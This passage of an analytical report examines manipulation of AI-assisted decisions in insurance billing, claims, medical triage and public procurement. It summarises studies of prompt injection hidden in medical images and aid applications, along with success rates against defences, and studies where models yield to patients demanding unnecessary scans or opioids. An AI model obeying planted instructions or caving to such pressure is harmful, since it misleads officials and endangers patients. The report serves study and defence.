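The insurers' main evidence comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of US insurers. Its researchers examined how often hospitals recorded mothers as anaemic from blood loss. Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study* reports that the share of mothers with this diagnosis rose from roughly 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% by early 2025 at the tenth of hospitals where recorded complexity had grown fastest. Yet the share of patients who received transfusions did not rise significantly, according to DHInsights.

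BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* estimates that this diagnosis added about $22 million in spending. It also estimates that coding accounted for about 20% of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. Nationally, BCBSA projects $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending that "may be tied" to AI-assisted coding.

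A newer BCBSA analysis, which Emerson (2026) covered in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, estimates $942 million in added costs through 2025. This figure covers BCBSA's member plans over three years, so it isn't a revision of the national projection (Bot Mutiny, *BCBSA: Hospital AI Coding Added $942M in Costs*, 2026). About 70% of it came from secondary diagnoses, which a hospital records in addition to the patient's main problem. BCBSA notes that a coder can derive such a diagnosis from a single laboratory value, which AI tools are good at spotting.

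None of these sums has been identified as fraud. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' accusations "unsubstantiated" and points to other causes of more intensive coding. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, thinks the study treats better documentation as aggressive coding, since many AI tools find conditions that doctors had noted but not coded.

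The transfusion figures can't show whether hospitals were recording anaemia more fully or coding it falsely. If 12% of mothers had always been anaemic and hospitals had recorded only a third of them, better records would triple the diagnosis rate without changing treatment, and so would false codes. A researcher could tell which happened by applying one definition of anaemia to the mothers' blood results from every year. If the share who met it stayed at 12%, the new codes were true, and if it stayed at 4%, most were false. Claims data generally show what the hospital billed, not the blood results, so the insurers' analysis can identify hospitals worth investigating but can't prove that their codes were false.

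Many of the mothers may also have had anaemia too mild to need treatment. If the insurer's rules pay extra for the diagnosis whether or not it affected care, the higher payment is correct under those rules. The makers of billing tools take a similar position in LaPointe (2026), *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, where they blame the healthcare billing system and not AI. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if a rule pays more for a diagnosis, providers will record that diagnosis more often.

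Insurers can profit from coding too. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for patients with more recorded illnesses. Researchers have ranked these insurers by their tendency to upcode. Hughes (2026), in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*, reports that two groups of shareholders allege in a lawsuit that UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing.

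### Photographs of damage

Evidence of altered photographs and documents comes mostly from home and car insurance. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that insurers now pay for damage they have seen only in pictures, and that image generators can produce photorealistic ones. The insurer's software receives an image file, sometimes with data about when and where it was taken. A person looking at the image sees a dented car or a flooded kitchen and has no reason to doubt it unless some detail is wrong.

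Developments Today's *Record Fraud Detection Amid Rising AI Abuse*, based on reporting by The Guardian, includes a real case in which somebody took a photograph of a van from social media and added cracks to the bumper. Claimants can also deceive insurers with unedited photographs. *Factsheet fraude verzekeraars 2025* (2025), from the Dutch insurers' association Verbond van Verzekeraars, describes a customer who claimed €500 for a broken television soon after buying a policy. A clock in the photographs showed a date before the policy began. The photographs were probably genuine, but the customer lied about when the damage happened.

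The number of claims that contain AI-made evidence is much harder to establish. The British insurer Aviva (2026) found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 each. It says that AI-generated images and manipulated documents are becoming more common, especially in car insurance, but gives no number for them. *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, nevertheless attributes the whole amount to AI tools. Aviva's total was a record partly because it included Direct Line, an insurer Aviva had just bought, for the first time.

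British insurers detected 98,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). Those figures cover every method of fraud, not only altered evidence. Ventavid, a vendor in this market, tried to trace one widely repeated figure for altered claim evidence and found no sample, period or definition behind it.

Surveys fill the gap, but they measure opinions. Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers, surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 claims professionals in the winter of 2025–26 for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study*. Among the youngest adults, 55% said they were at least somewhat likely to bend the rules by slightly editing a photo or document for a claim, compared with 12% of baby boomers. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that, in the same survey,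 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast, 15% to exaggerate damage and 13% to create a photo of damage that never occurred. Someone who brightens a dark photo of a real leak isn't seeking a wrong decision, so an insurer can learn little about fraud from the 52% figure.

Almost all the insurers in the survey (99%) had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. As with the hiring managers who had caught hidden prompts, this is compatible with a very low rate of altered claims. If one claim in 1,000 contained altered evidence, someone who had seen 4,600 claims would have a 99% chance of having seen at least one that did. Risk & Insurance's *Younger Consumers More Willing to Alter Insurance Claim Photos* adds that 66% of insurers believe such fraud often goes undetected, which may be true, though nobody can count the undetected cases.

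Aviva's figures suggest that exaggeration is a bigger problem than invention. Its detected home insurance fraud rose by 15% in 2025, often because customers had inflated a genuine claim. Aviva rejects the entire claim when it discovers this, so a customer with a real loss of £5,000 who adds £1,000 risks losing the full £5,000. On average, they lose money by exaggerating if the insurer detects more than one case in six. Cheaper editing doesn't change this calculation much, although in models of costly falsification it leads to larger exaggerations.

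Honest claimants suffer badly when an insurer mistakes real evidence for a fake, and those whose only evidence is a video have few ways to prove it is real. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues found in *Accidents that never happened* that off-the-shelf tools for detecting generated images gave mixed results. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* that Sarah Durkin, an investigator at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries about people dismissing real footage as AI.

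### Denials that favour the insurer

An insurer gains from rejecting a valid claim, just as a claimant gains from having an invalid one approved. The best-known case over automated denials is a class action that patients' families and others filed against UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reports the central allegation, that the company used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients on its Medicare Advantage plans. The program, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital.

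UnitedHealth has replied that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the case has survived a major challenge. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents about the program. Potter and Zachary are critics of the industry, and the allegations remain unproved.

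The plaintiffs in the case allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. News reports often call this a 90% error rate, but it covers only the appealed denials, and the overall error rate can't be calculated from it. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 45 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of wrong denials could be as low as 4.5%, if everyone with a good case appealed, or as high as 99.5%, if the other 950 also had good cases but didn't appeal. A high reversal rate does show that something is wrong with the denials people contest.

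A random sample of denials can show how often insurers wrongly refuse requests. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of such a sample from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The denials dated from 2019 and the review wasn't about AI, so it can't show whether software made wrongful denials more or less common. But the 13% figure suggests that wrongful denials are common enough to matter even when the error rate is far below 90%.

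Investors have also sued CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, alleging that it concealed from shareholders how much of its profit depended on AI. A judge in New York has let part of the case go ahead, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The ruling doesn't decide whether CVS wrongly denied anyone's insurance claim.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) also accuses insurers of using supposed upcoding as a pretext for systematically paying less, and of forcing providers into burdensome appeals to get what they are owed. The alleged practice is the reverse of upcoding, because the insurer replaces a correct code with one that pays less. The hospitals' evidence for how often insurers do this without justification is no stronger than the insurers' evidence about AI coding.

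### Who controls the threshold

A dishonest claimant can change only the submission, but the insurer can leave every submission alone and move the threshold. To see how strong the temptation is, suppose that a model gives a claim the probability *s* of being valid and that paying it would cost *L*. If the insurer denies a valid claim, there is a chance *a* that the patient appeals and wins, and the insurer then pays *L* plus an extra cost *h* for legal work and penalties. An insurer that cared only about money would deny the claim whenever

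$$s\,a\,(L+h) < L, \qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad s < \frac{L}{a\,(L+h)}.$$

If care costs $10,000, a wrong denial has a 5% chance of being successfully appealed, and each lost appeal costs the insurer an extra $2,000, then denying a claim that is certainly valid costs the insurer $600 on average, while paying it costs $10,000. The formula gives a threshold above 1, which no claim can reach. A system that weighted wrong approvals and wrong denials equally would use a threshold of 0.5. The selfish insurer would choose 0.5 only if each lost appeal cost it an extra $390,000. If half of wrongly denied patients appealed and won, an extra $30,000 would be enough. Making appeals easier can therefore lower the insurer's threshold as much as a very large fine would.

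Real insurers don't deny every claim, because they have contracts to honour and customers who can leave. The example still shows why outsiders should scrutinise an insurer's threshold even when nobody has tampered with the model. If managers set the threshold at 0.9 to save money, they are manipulating decisions under a plan that promises to cover care that is probably necessary. The same threshold is only a harsh policy if the plan openly requires near-certainty.

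A threshold alone doesn't show why it was set. In the grant example, a programme raised its threshold from 70 to 85 because applicants had inflated their scores, which is a defensible reason. An insurer that believes hospitals are upcoding can give the same reason. Hospitals that expect more denials then have more cause to search their records for every diagnosis that might help. An honest provider who neither upcodes nor searches records this way loses money to both insurers and other hospitals.

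An outside attack affects the claims that the attacker chose, and each of those claims includes false or altered information or strategically leaves something out. When an insurer changes a threshold to serve its own interests, the change affects every claim that scores between the old setting and the new one, and the files contain nothing suspicious. The insurer usually wants one kind of error, the denial of expensive valid claims, no matter whose they are. Evidence of its intent is in its settings, savings targets and internal messages, which outsiders seldom see without a court order like the one in the UnitedHealth case.

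An insurer that can't change a model's threshold has more reason to tamper with the input. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a government rule that required insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a specified model confirmed the disease. An insurer could then make invisible changes to images of mild cases so that the model missed the disease. Finlayson and colleagues suggest sending the original images to an independent third party for analysis, which would protect against tampering by insurers as well as doctors.

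## Medical triage: gaining priority at another patient's expense

When a hospital wrongly gives someone priority, the loss falls on the few patients who were next in line, one of whom may be seriously ill. The loss from a false insurance claim, by contrast, is shared by all the insurer's customers.

Emergency triage decides who needs care soonest and leaves the diagnosis for later. According to *ELICITED* (2026), a study of AI triage conversations, the urgency of the same complaint can vary greatly depending on when it started, how it is changing, and the patient's history and medicines. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse assigns each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) had language models compare two patients at a time using their triage information. Enough of these comparisons produce a ranking. Imaging software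 can also affect priority by moving suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list.

The inputs come from different sources. Patients describe their own symptoms, so they can easily exaggerate them, but a nurse usually measures their blood pressure. A referring doctor writes part of the record, and an outside clinic may supply the scan.

### Five patients and one doctor

Suppose five patients arrive together and one doctor sees them in order of their urgency scores, spending 30 minutes on each. Emil, the least urgent, exaggerates his symptoms and raises his score from 30 to 80. (The people and numbers are invented.)

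| Patient | True score | Wait if Emil is honest | Wait if Emil exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Ben | 75 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Carla | 60 | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| David | 45 | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Emil | 30 | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |

The waits add up to 300 minutes either way. Emil saves 90 minutes, while Ben, Carla and David each lose 30. If a minute of waiting does harm in proportion to a patient's true score, Emil gains 90 × 30 = 2,700 points and the other three lose 30 × (75 + 60 + 45) = 5,400. In general, a manipulator with true score *u<sub>m</sub>* who overtakes *k* patients with true scores *u<sub>i</sub>* causes a net harm of

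$$t\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i-u_m),$$

where *t* is the time the doctor spends on each patient. This is always positive if the original order was correct, because everyone the manipulator overtakes was more urgent.

The actual harm is less evenly spread. If Ben has an infection that becomes dangerous after 45 minutes, moving from second place to third puts him at risk, while Carla and David may only have a longer wait. Ben also has no way of knowing why he waited.

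### Who gains from a wrong place in the queue

Patients have the most obvious motive. In their survey, Chang and colleagues give the example of a patient seeking a higher place on a surgery waitlist. They add that telemedicine makes this easier because patients supply more of the data themselves. Some patients want the opposite error, a false negative that hides a condition they find shameful.

A referring doctor might exaggerate out of sympathy, or to keep a patient who would otherwise go elsewhere. A hospital may prefer lower scores. Suppose it has promised to see everyone with a score above 70 within 30 minutes, and Emil's lie makes it miss that target for Ben. Changing Ben's score to 65 would remove the failure from the hospital's statistics. A supplier gains if patients who use its product get priority, or if a model recommends more of the supplier's tests.

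### Intensive care as a way up the liver list

Doctors manipulated medical queues long before AI was involved. Until March 2002, US patients in intensive care had priority for liver transplants, even over sicker patients outside it. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* recounts press reports that some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients spent weekends at home, and that one was at a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, fined the university $2 million.

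The reform replaced intensive-care status and waiting time with MELD, a score calculated from three blood tests. In the following year, the share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, although recipients were slightly sicker on average. Snyder compared areas that had one transplant centre with areas where several competed for the same livers.

| | Year before reform | Year after reform |
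|---|---|---|
| From intensive care, one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| From intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score in intensive care, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD score in intensive care, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Competing centres had apparently been admitting healthier patients to intensive care to move them up the list. A centre that refused would have lost livers to its rivals. But Snyder found no evidence that the practice diverted livers from the sickest patients overall, probably because each centre moved its own sickest patients up and the effects cancelled out. That finding rests on averages, so it doesn't rule out harm to individual patients at an honest centre. The unnecessary admissions also used up intensive-care beds.

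### Falsified records in Germany

Blood tests are harder to manipulate than a choice of ward, but a hospital can still report them falsely. An anonymous caller reported the transplant clinic at Göttingen's university hospital, and the case became public in 2012. Investigators found falsified records in 75% of the cases they examined there, according to *A revealing scandal* (Rehsmann, 2023). Some records falsely said that patients were on dialysis, which raised their priority. Other false records helped patients whose tumours or recent drinking should have excluded them under the rules, although German courts later found the rule requiring six months without alcohol unconstitutional.

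The Irish Times' *Doctor allegedly manipulated organ transplant lists* reports that inconsistencies in the false data exposed the manipulation. In the article, Hans Lilie, who chaired the German Medical Association's transplant commission, said the victims were hard to identify because the longer wait might have made no difference to the first 14 patients on the list but might have affected the fifteenth. Prosecutors charged the head surgeon with eleven counts of manslaughter, but the courts acquitted him. Falsifying the data wasn't a crime at the time, and nobody could establish whether anyone had died because of it.

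Healthcare in Europe's *Organ donation* says that surgeons' pay had depended on how many operations they did. Rehsmann also interviewed the director of another clinic, where investigators found manipulation in 32% of the cases they examined. The director said that surgeons competed for status by how many transplants they did, and that his clinic had gone from 47 liver transplants a year to 85. The Local reports that doctors at a Berlin heart centre also prescribed the wrong medicines to make patients look sicker, which could harm the patients they were trying to help.

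Germany now audits transplant centres on site at least every three years, whether or not anyone suspects them, and has a confidential office for reports of wrongdoing. The German Medical Association's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* says that auditors completed reviews of 58 of the country's 127 transplant programmes in the year to November 2025, half of them on paper only. Like random checks on insurance claims, routine audits can deter people who know how to avoid suspicion. But these reviews mostly covered transplants from 2019 to 2021, too late to help anyone who had missed out on an organ.

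### Hearts given before the review

Since October 2018, the US has ranked adults waiting for a heart transplant in six levels. A hospital can request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for a level, and the patient moves up immediately, before a regional board reviews the request. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined 8,269 patients with such requests. A quarter received a heart before the board had received the application, and boards later denied requests for 115 of them.

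Without those exceptions, the 115 hearts could have gone to any of 7,381 other candidates. Within six weeks, 117 of these candidates died or became too ill to stay on the list. At most 115 candidates missed out on a heart because of the exceptions. If their risk matched the 1.6% average for the bypassed group, about two of them would have died or become too ill in that time. The true number may be higher, since the hearts would have gone to the most urgent candidates first.

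A denied request isn't necessarily dishonest, and boards approved about 97% of requests. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that death rates among patients with exceptions roughly matched their priority levels, although in the top two levels they were lower than among patients without exceptions. Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before patients move up. In 2019, liver allocation adopted a central board that reviews requests in advance. Approvals then fell, and deaths on the waiting list did not rise.

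Hospitals can also raise a patient's priority by changing the treatment. The 2018 rules gave high priority to patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart. Among urgent patients who weren't on a heart-lung machine, the share with a pump rose from 12% to 42%, according to *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%, perhaps partly because the average wait fell from 71 days to 19. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* notes that doctors may favour the pump because it is easy to use, so the increase doesn't prove gaming. A pump is suspicious when it does little for the patient except raise their priority. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* found that patients with certain stiff, thickened or malformed hearts seemed to move up through balloon pumps, although the devices the new rules favour don't generally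 benefit them.

### Experiments on diagnosis and advice

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on diagnosis in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They asked four models to describe scans, skin photographs, tissue slides and other images of 18 confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they told the model to report a healthy organ, placing the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown before it. Some of the text in the images was too faint or small for people to notice easily.

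| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Adding a second model to check the first one's answer didn't help. Telling the models to behave ethically reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but did not protect the other three models. The models date from 2024, and three images of each type are too few to determine which types are safest.

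Every attack in this study hid a cancer, which would lower a patient's priority. That might suit someone who wants to avoid paying for treatment, but not a patient who wants to be seen sooner. Chang and colleagues describe an earlier system called Jekyll that is closer to what such a patient would need, because it altered chest X-rays and retinal images to suggest a disease of the attacker's choice. A clinic that supplies scans could use either method to change a patient's priority, or to bill for more treatment.

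*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested how models responded to real patient notes when given malicious instructions to discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations or order unnecessary tests. GPT-4o's recommendations for vaccination fell from 88% of patients to 6%, and those for MRI scans rose from 30% to 94%. Retraining the model on false answers had similar effects and hardly changed its scores on standard medical exams. Extra MRI recommendations would profit a scanning company and lengthen the queue for everyone else who needs a scan. However, the attacker needs control of the model's instructions or training, which a patient normally doesn't have.

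### Experiments on triage

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases, varied details such as the patient's race and what relatives said, and collected 960 recommendations from OpenAI's consumer health tool. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13% of the time when friends or relatives played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care. Other people's opinions can therefore affect a patient's priority, but the study didn't test relatives who exaggerated the symptoms.

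Even without any pressure, the tool recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, though these covered only asthma and a complication of diabetes. It made no such errors in a separate test of 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. A later test of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk cases. The later test used different questions, so comparing its results with the earlier ones doesn't measure how much the technology has improved.

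A patient's tone can change a recommendation even when the facts stay the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten doctors on whether patients needed home care, a visit or a test. GPT-4o scored roughly 91% on the original cases, about the same as the doctors, but 10 percentage points lower when the same cases used more emotional language. The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and changing the patient's gender or tone often made this worse. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, so real patients' wording might have different effects.

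*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while another model played a patient who kept demanding an unnecessary CT scan, antibiotic or opioid through ten exchanges. Two models never gave in, while others gave in most of the time. Patients who expressed fear, cited research or simply persisted had similar success rates, between 35% and 39%. Requests for CT scans succeeded most often, at 44%.

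None of these experiments tested patients who invented or exaggerated symptoms to move up a queue, and none of the studies reports a real case of manipulated AI triage. The organ scandals show that people will manipulate a medical queue when the stakes are high, and the experiments show that models can be sensitive to inputs a manipulator could change. How often people manipulate AI triage to gain priority is unknown.

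### Fear, exaggeration and disbelief

Emil might not have lied. A frightened person with a mild illness may honestly call the pain unbearable, and a stoical person having a heart attack may call theirs discomfort. People also use different words for the same symptom, especially in a second language. The triage system receives the same sentence from a liar and a frightened patient, and a normal test result later doesn't show which one wrote it.

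Treating patients' reports with suspicion can harm honest patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients report symptoms that put them second in a queue like the one above. Of these, 950 are as ill as Ben and 50 are exaggerating like Emil. Software flags 80% of the exaggerators and 10% of the honest patients, and the hospital lowers every flagged patient's score to 40. The hospital therefore lowers the scores of 40 exaggerators and 95 honest patients.

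Each exaggerator the software catches goes back to last place, which prevents 2,700 points of harm. Each honest patient it wrongly flags drops from second place to fourth and waits an extra hour, losing 4,500 points, while Carla and David together gain 3,150, for a net harm of 1,350. Over 1,000 patients, the software prevents 108,000 points of harm and causes 128,250. It would do more good than harm only if more than about 6% of these patients were exaggerating, and the required share would be higher if an hour's delay could kill someone like Ben.

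Disbelief would probably affect some patients more than others. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites research in which US emergency departments gave the wrong triage level to about a third of the most urgent cases, and Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get too low a priority. Software that learned from such decisions could repeat the pattern. Patients who expect disbelief may also stay quiet when their symptoms get worse in the waiting room.

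A hospital can often take a measurement instead of judging a patient's honesty. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for 95% of cases that needed only home care, but this fell to 34% when Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and vital signs. In emergencies, these measurements gave no clear benefit. The tool recommended too little care in 56% of responses with them and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the asthma case, its response identified a warning sign in the patient's carbon dioxide level, then gave a reason to dismiss it.

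## Procurement and public grants: bidders who write what the evaluator reads

A public buyer has to choose a supplier before anyone has done the work, so it relies mostly on the bidders' written promises. It has no equivalent of the blood test a hospital can use to check an exaggerated symptom. Public procurement makes up about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Officials who decide on grants and aid also depend on what applicants write, although they often judge each application against fixed rules rather than against other applications.

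### Where AI enters a tender

A tender, the competition for a public contract, starts with officials looking for possible suppliers and writing the requirements and scoring criteria. Once the bids arrive, evaluators check whether each one meets the mandatory requirements, summarise it, score its quality and weigh the quality against the price. AI can help with each of these steps.

So far, governments seem to use AI more for other procurement tasks than for evaluating bids. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* lists 37 uses, and most are chatbots that answer questions about procurement, tools that classify or extract data, or software that looks for fraud and collusion. One system matches small businesses with US defence contracts. Only one entry, for South Africa's National Treasury, describes algorithms that score suppliers for contract awards.

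US Special Operations Command has told bidders for one contract that AI may summarise their proposals, check them against the requirements and point out possible strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that officials will make all final judgments. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* objects that when a buyer weighs quality against price, the strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award. The law firm represents contractors, but its objection seems right. The Georgia Technology Authority (2025), a US state agency, has introduced a framework that uses AI to evaluate bids against technical, financial and ethical criteria. There are probably other examples.

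A bidder can try to influence an AI system that evaluates bids by hiding instructions in its bid, or by describing its claims in wording that the model tends to score highly. An official can get the same result by writing criteria that favour one bidder, without anyone tampering with the bid.

### Six attacks on a municipal assistant

The most detailed evidence on planted instructions comes from applications for municipal aid. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built an assistant like those Spanish authorities have begun to introduce. It reads an application form and its attachments, summarises the case, extracts the main data, decides where the file should go and checks the application against the eligibility rules. An official would then make the decision. The rules came from three real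 schemes: a housing allowance for young people, a digitalisation grant for small businesses, and emergency social aid.

The attacker in this study is an ordinary applicant who controls only the submission. Every attacked file described someone who didn't meet the scheme's rules, and the official form fields were left unchanged, so the correct answer was always the same. Cisneros-González and colleagues tested six attack goals, placing the planted text in five parts of the file and wording it in five ways. They ran every combination on four small models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Mistral, under five levels of defence, for a total of 3,000 runs.

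One defence, datamarking, inserts markers throughout the applicant's text to signal that it is untrusted. Delimiting marks where that text begins and ends and tells the model to prioritise the official instructions. The guardrail is a simple filter that checks that text for commands before the model reads it. In the table, each percentage for a single goal comes from 100 runs, and the last row comes from separate tests on 200 honest files per defence.

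| Attacker's goal | No defence | Datamarking | Delimiting | Guardrail | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to approve the applicant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Unmet requirement marked as met | 6% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| False summary | 8% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| File sent to the wrong place | 38% | 33% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| Internal decision rules revealed | 17% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
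| False payment or contact details | 26% | 13% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| **All attacks** | 15.8% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| **Honest files handled correctly** | 80.5% | 59.0% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 59.0% |

The fall in the attack success rate from 15.8% to 2.3% comes almost entirely from attacks on routing, internal rules and payment details. Those succeeded 81 times in 300 runs without a defence and twice with all three. An applicant who wants undeserved aid would more likely seek an approval, a requirement marked as met or a flattering summary. Attacks with those aims succeeded 14 times in 300 without a defence and 12 times with all three. The defences therefore did almost nothing against the attacks closest to targeted manipulation, though these seldom worked even without a defence.

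The most successful attack would be of little use to most applicants. One planted instruction told the assistant to treat the file as a duplicate and archive it, which someone applying for aid would not want. False payment details would mainly help a dishonest intermediary who fills in forms for other people. Leaked decision rules could help with a second attempt.

Cisneros-González and colleagues also rated the potential harm of each successful attack from 0 to 4. Misrouting averaged 1, while false payment details and leaked rules averaged 4, so they conclude that the most frequent successes aren't the most harmful. This follows largely from their scale, which assigns a 4 to any false payment detail or leaked rule and a 1 to a routing error without direct material consequences.

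Attempts to get an approval succeeded in only 5 of 500 runs. All five were runs with the guardrail on, though that is probably chance. Ordinary errors were far more common, and with no attack or defence the assistant got something wrong in 39 of 200 honest files. One wrong checklist item counted as a failure, even when the assistant's overall proposal was right. Datamarking raised the failures to 82, apparently because the markers made honest text harder for the models to read.

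Suppose a council receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 contain planted text in the same mix as in the experiment. Adding datamarking and delimiting to the guardrail would stop about three more attacks, but it would also lead the council to mishandle about 2,130 more honest applications. The guardrail alone did no measurable harm to honest applicants, so it is the better choice on these numbers.

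### The figure on the form and the figure in the letter

Suppose an aid scheme has an income limit of €20,000 and an applicant declares €26,000 on the official form. An attached letter mentions an income of €18,500. The letter contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands has nothing to remove. If the assistant puts €18,500 in its summary, an official who relies on it may never notice the figure on the form.

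Cisneros-González and colleagues call this a provenance gap. Datamarking labels the letter as untrusted, but nothing makes the model use the form's value when the two disagree. Once a number is in the summary, a reader can't tell whether it came from the official field or from text the applicant controlled. They found that most successful attacks on summaries worked by supplying a plausible number. Explicit commands to alter the record tended to fail or to make the assistant report the discrepancy.

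They present the gap as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. Only about 30 of the 500 attacks on summaries succeeded, and that count is probably too high, because a language model did the scoring and manual checks found that some summaries scored as successes had reported the record faithfully. The idea still makes sense, and it fits the experiments with résumés, where invented experience usually worked better than commands. They propose comparing the finished summary with the official fields, but they haven't tested this remedy.

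This comparison works only when the official field is true. The applicant in the example told the truth on the form and planted a lie elsewhere, which would be strange if the form were easy to falsify. It makes more sense if the official figure comes from a tax office, or if a false declaration is a crime and a stray sentence in an attachment is easier to explain away.

### From aid applications to bids

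Bids have official fields too, such as the price table, and a buyer can check a claimed certificate against the issuer's register. But no register records how well a supplier will manage a project that hasn't started. For the parts of a bid that earn quality points, the buyer often has only the bidder's text and no independent source to check the summary against.

The 1.0% success rate for approvals gives a public buyer little reassurance. A successful attack on an aid application had to turn a clear rejection into an approval. In a tender, several bids may already meet the requirements, and a few extra points can decide which one wins. The study didn't test scores or rankings. When Baxi and colleagues tested résumé rankings, a single instruction often moved a weaker candidate above all the stronger ones in one of the two models they used.

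Attacks in hidden text and metadata succeeded least often in the municipal study, at 4.7% compared with 12.5% for visible free text. That difference may not hold for real bids, because the models received each attachment as a structured record, apparently with hidden text in a separate field, whereas software that reads an actual PDF may mix hidden and visible text. The study also used fixed attacks, and a determined bidder would adjust them after seeing what failed.

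Success rates for the four models ranged from 1.9% to 15.1%, so a buyer's choice of model could matter as much as the buyer's defences. A bidder who doesn't know which model the buyer uses can't rely on any of these rates.

### What the models made of 123 Ohio bids

McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo (2026) had three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1, score 123 bids for 31 complex IT projects that the State of Ohio ran in 2023 and 2024. They compared the results with the scores that procurement staff had given. Their study, *Do Humans and GAI See Eye to Eye?*, appeared in the *Journal of Business Logistics*, and Supply Chain Now summarises it in *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*.

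The models' scores matched the staff's fairly well on compliance, such as whether a bid included the required documents and met the technical specifications, and stayed fairly stable when the models scored the same bid again. Scores were much less stable for what distinguishes one qualified supplier from another, such as past experience, innovation and added value. The same model with the same prompt could give the same bid noticeably different scores. A difference from the staff's score doesn't prove that a model was wrong, because the staff can be wrong too, but when a model gives the same bid two different scores, at least one of them must be wrong.

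Suppose, using invented numbers, that bid A deserves 80 points and bid B deserves 77, and that each run adds a random error to each score with a standard deviation of 4 points. B then beats A in about 30% of single runs. If the buyer averages nine runs, B wins only about 6% of the time.

Averaging does not protect against manipulation. If B's wording reliably adds 6 points, B wins about 70% of single runs and 94% of nine-run averages, because averaging reduces random error but keeps the bias. An official who favours B can more simply run the tool up to three times and keep the first result that puts B ahead. This works about 65% of the time, even without special wording.

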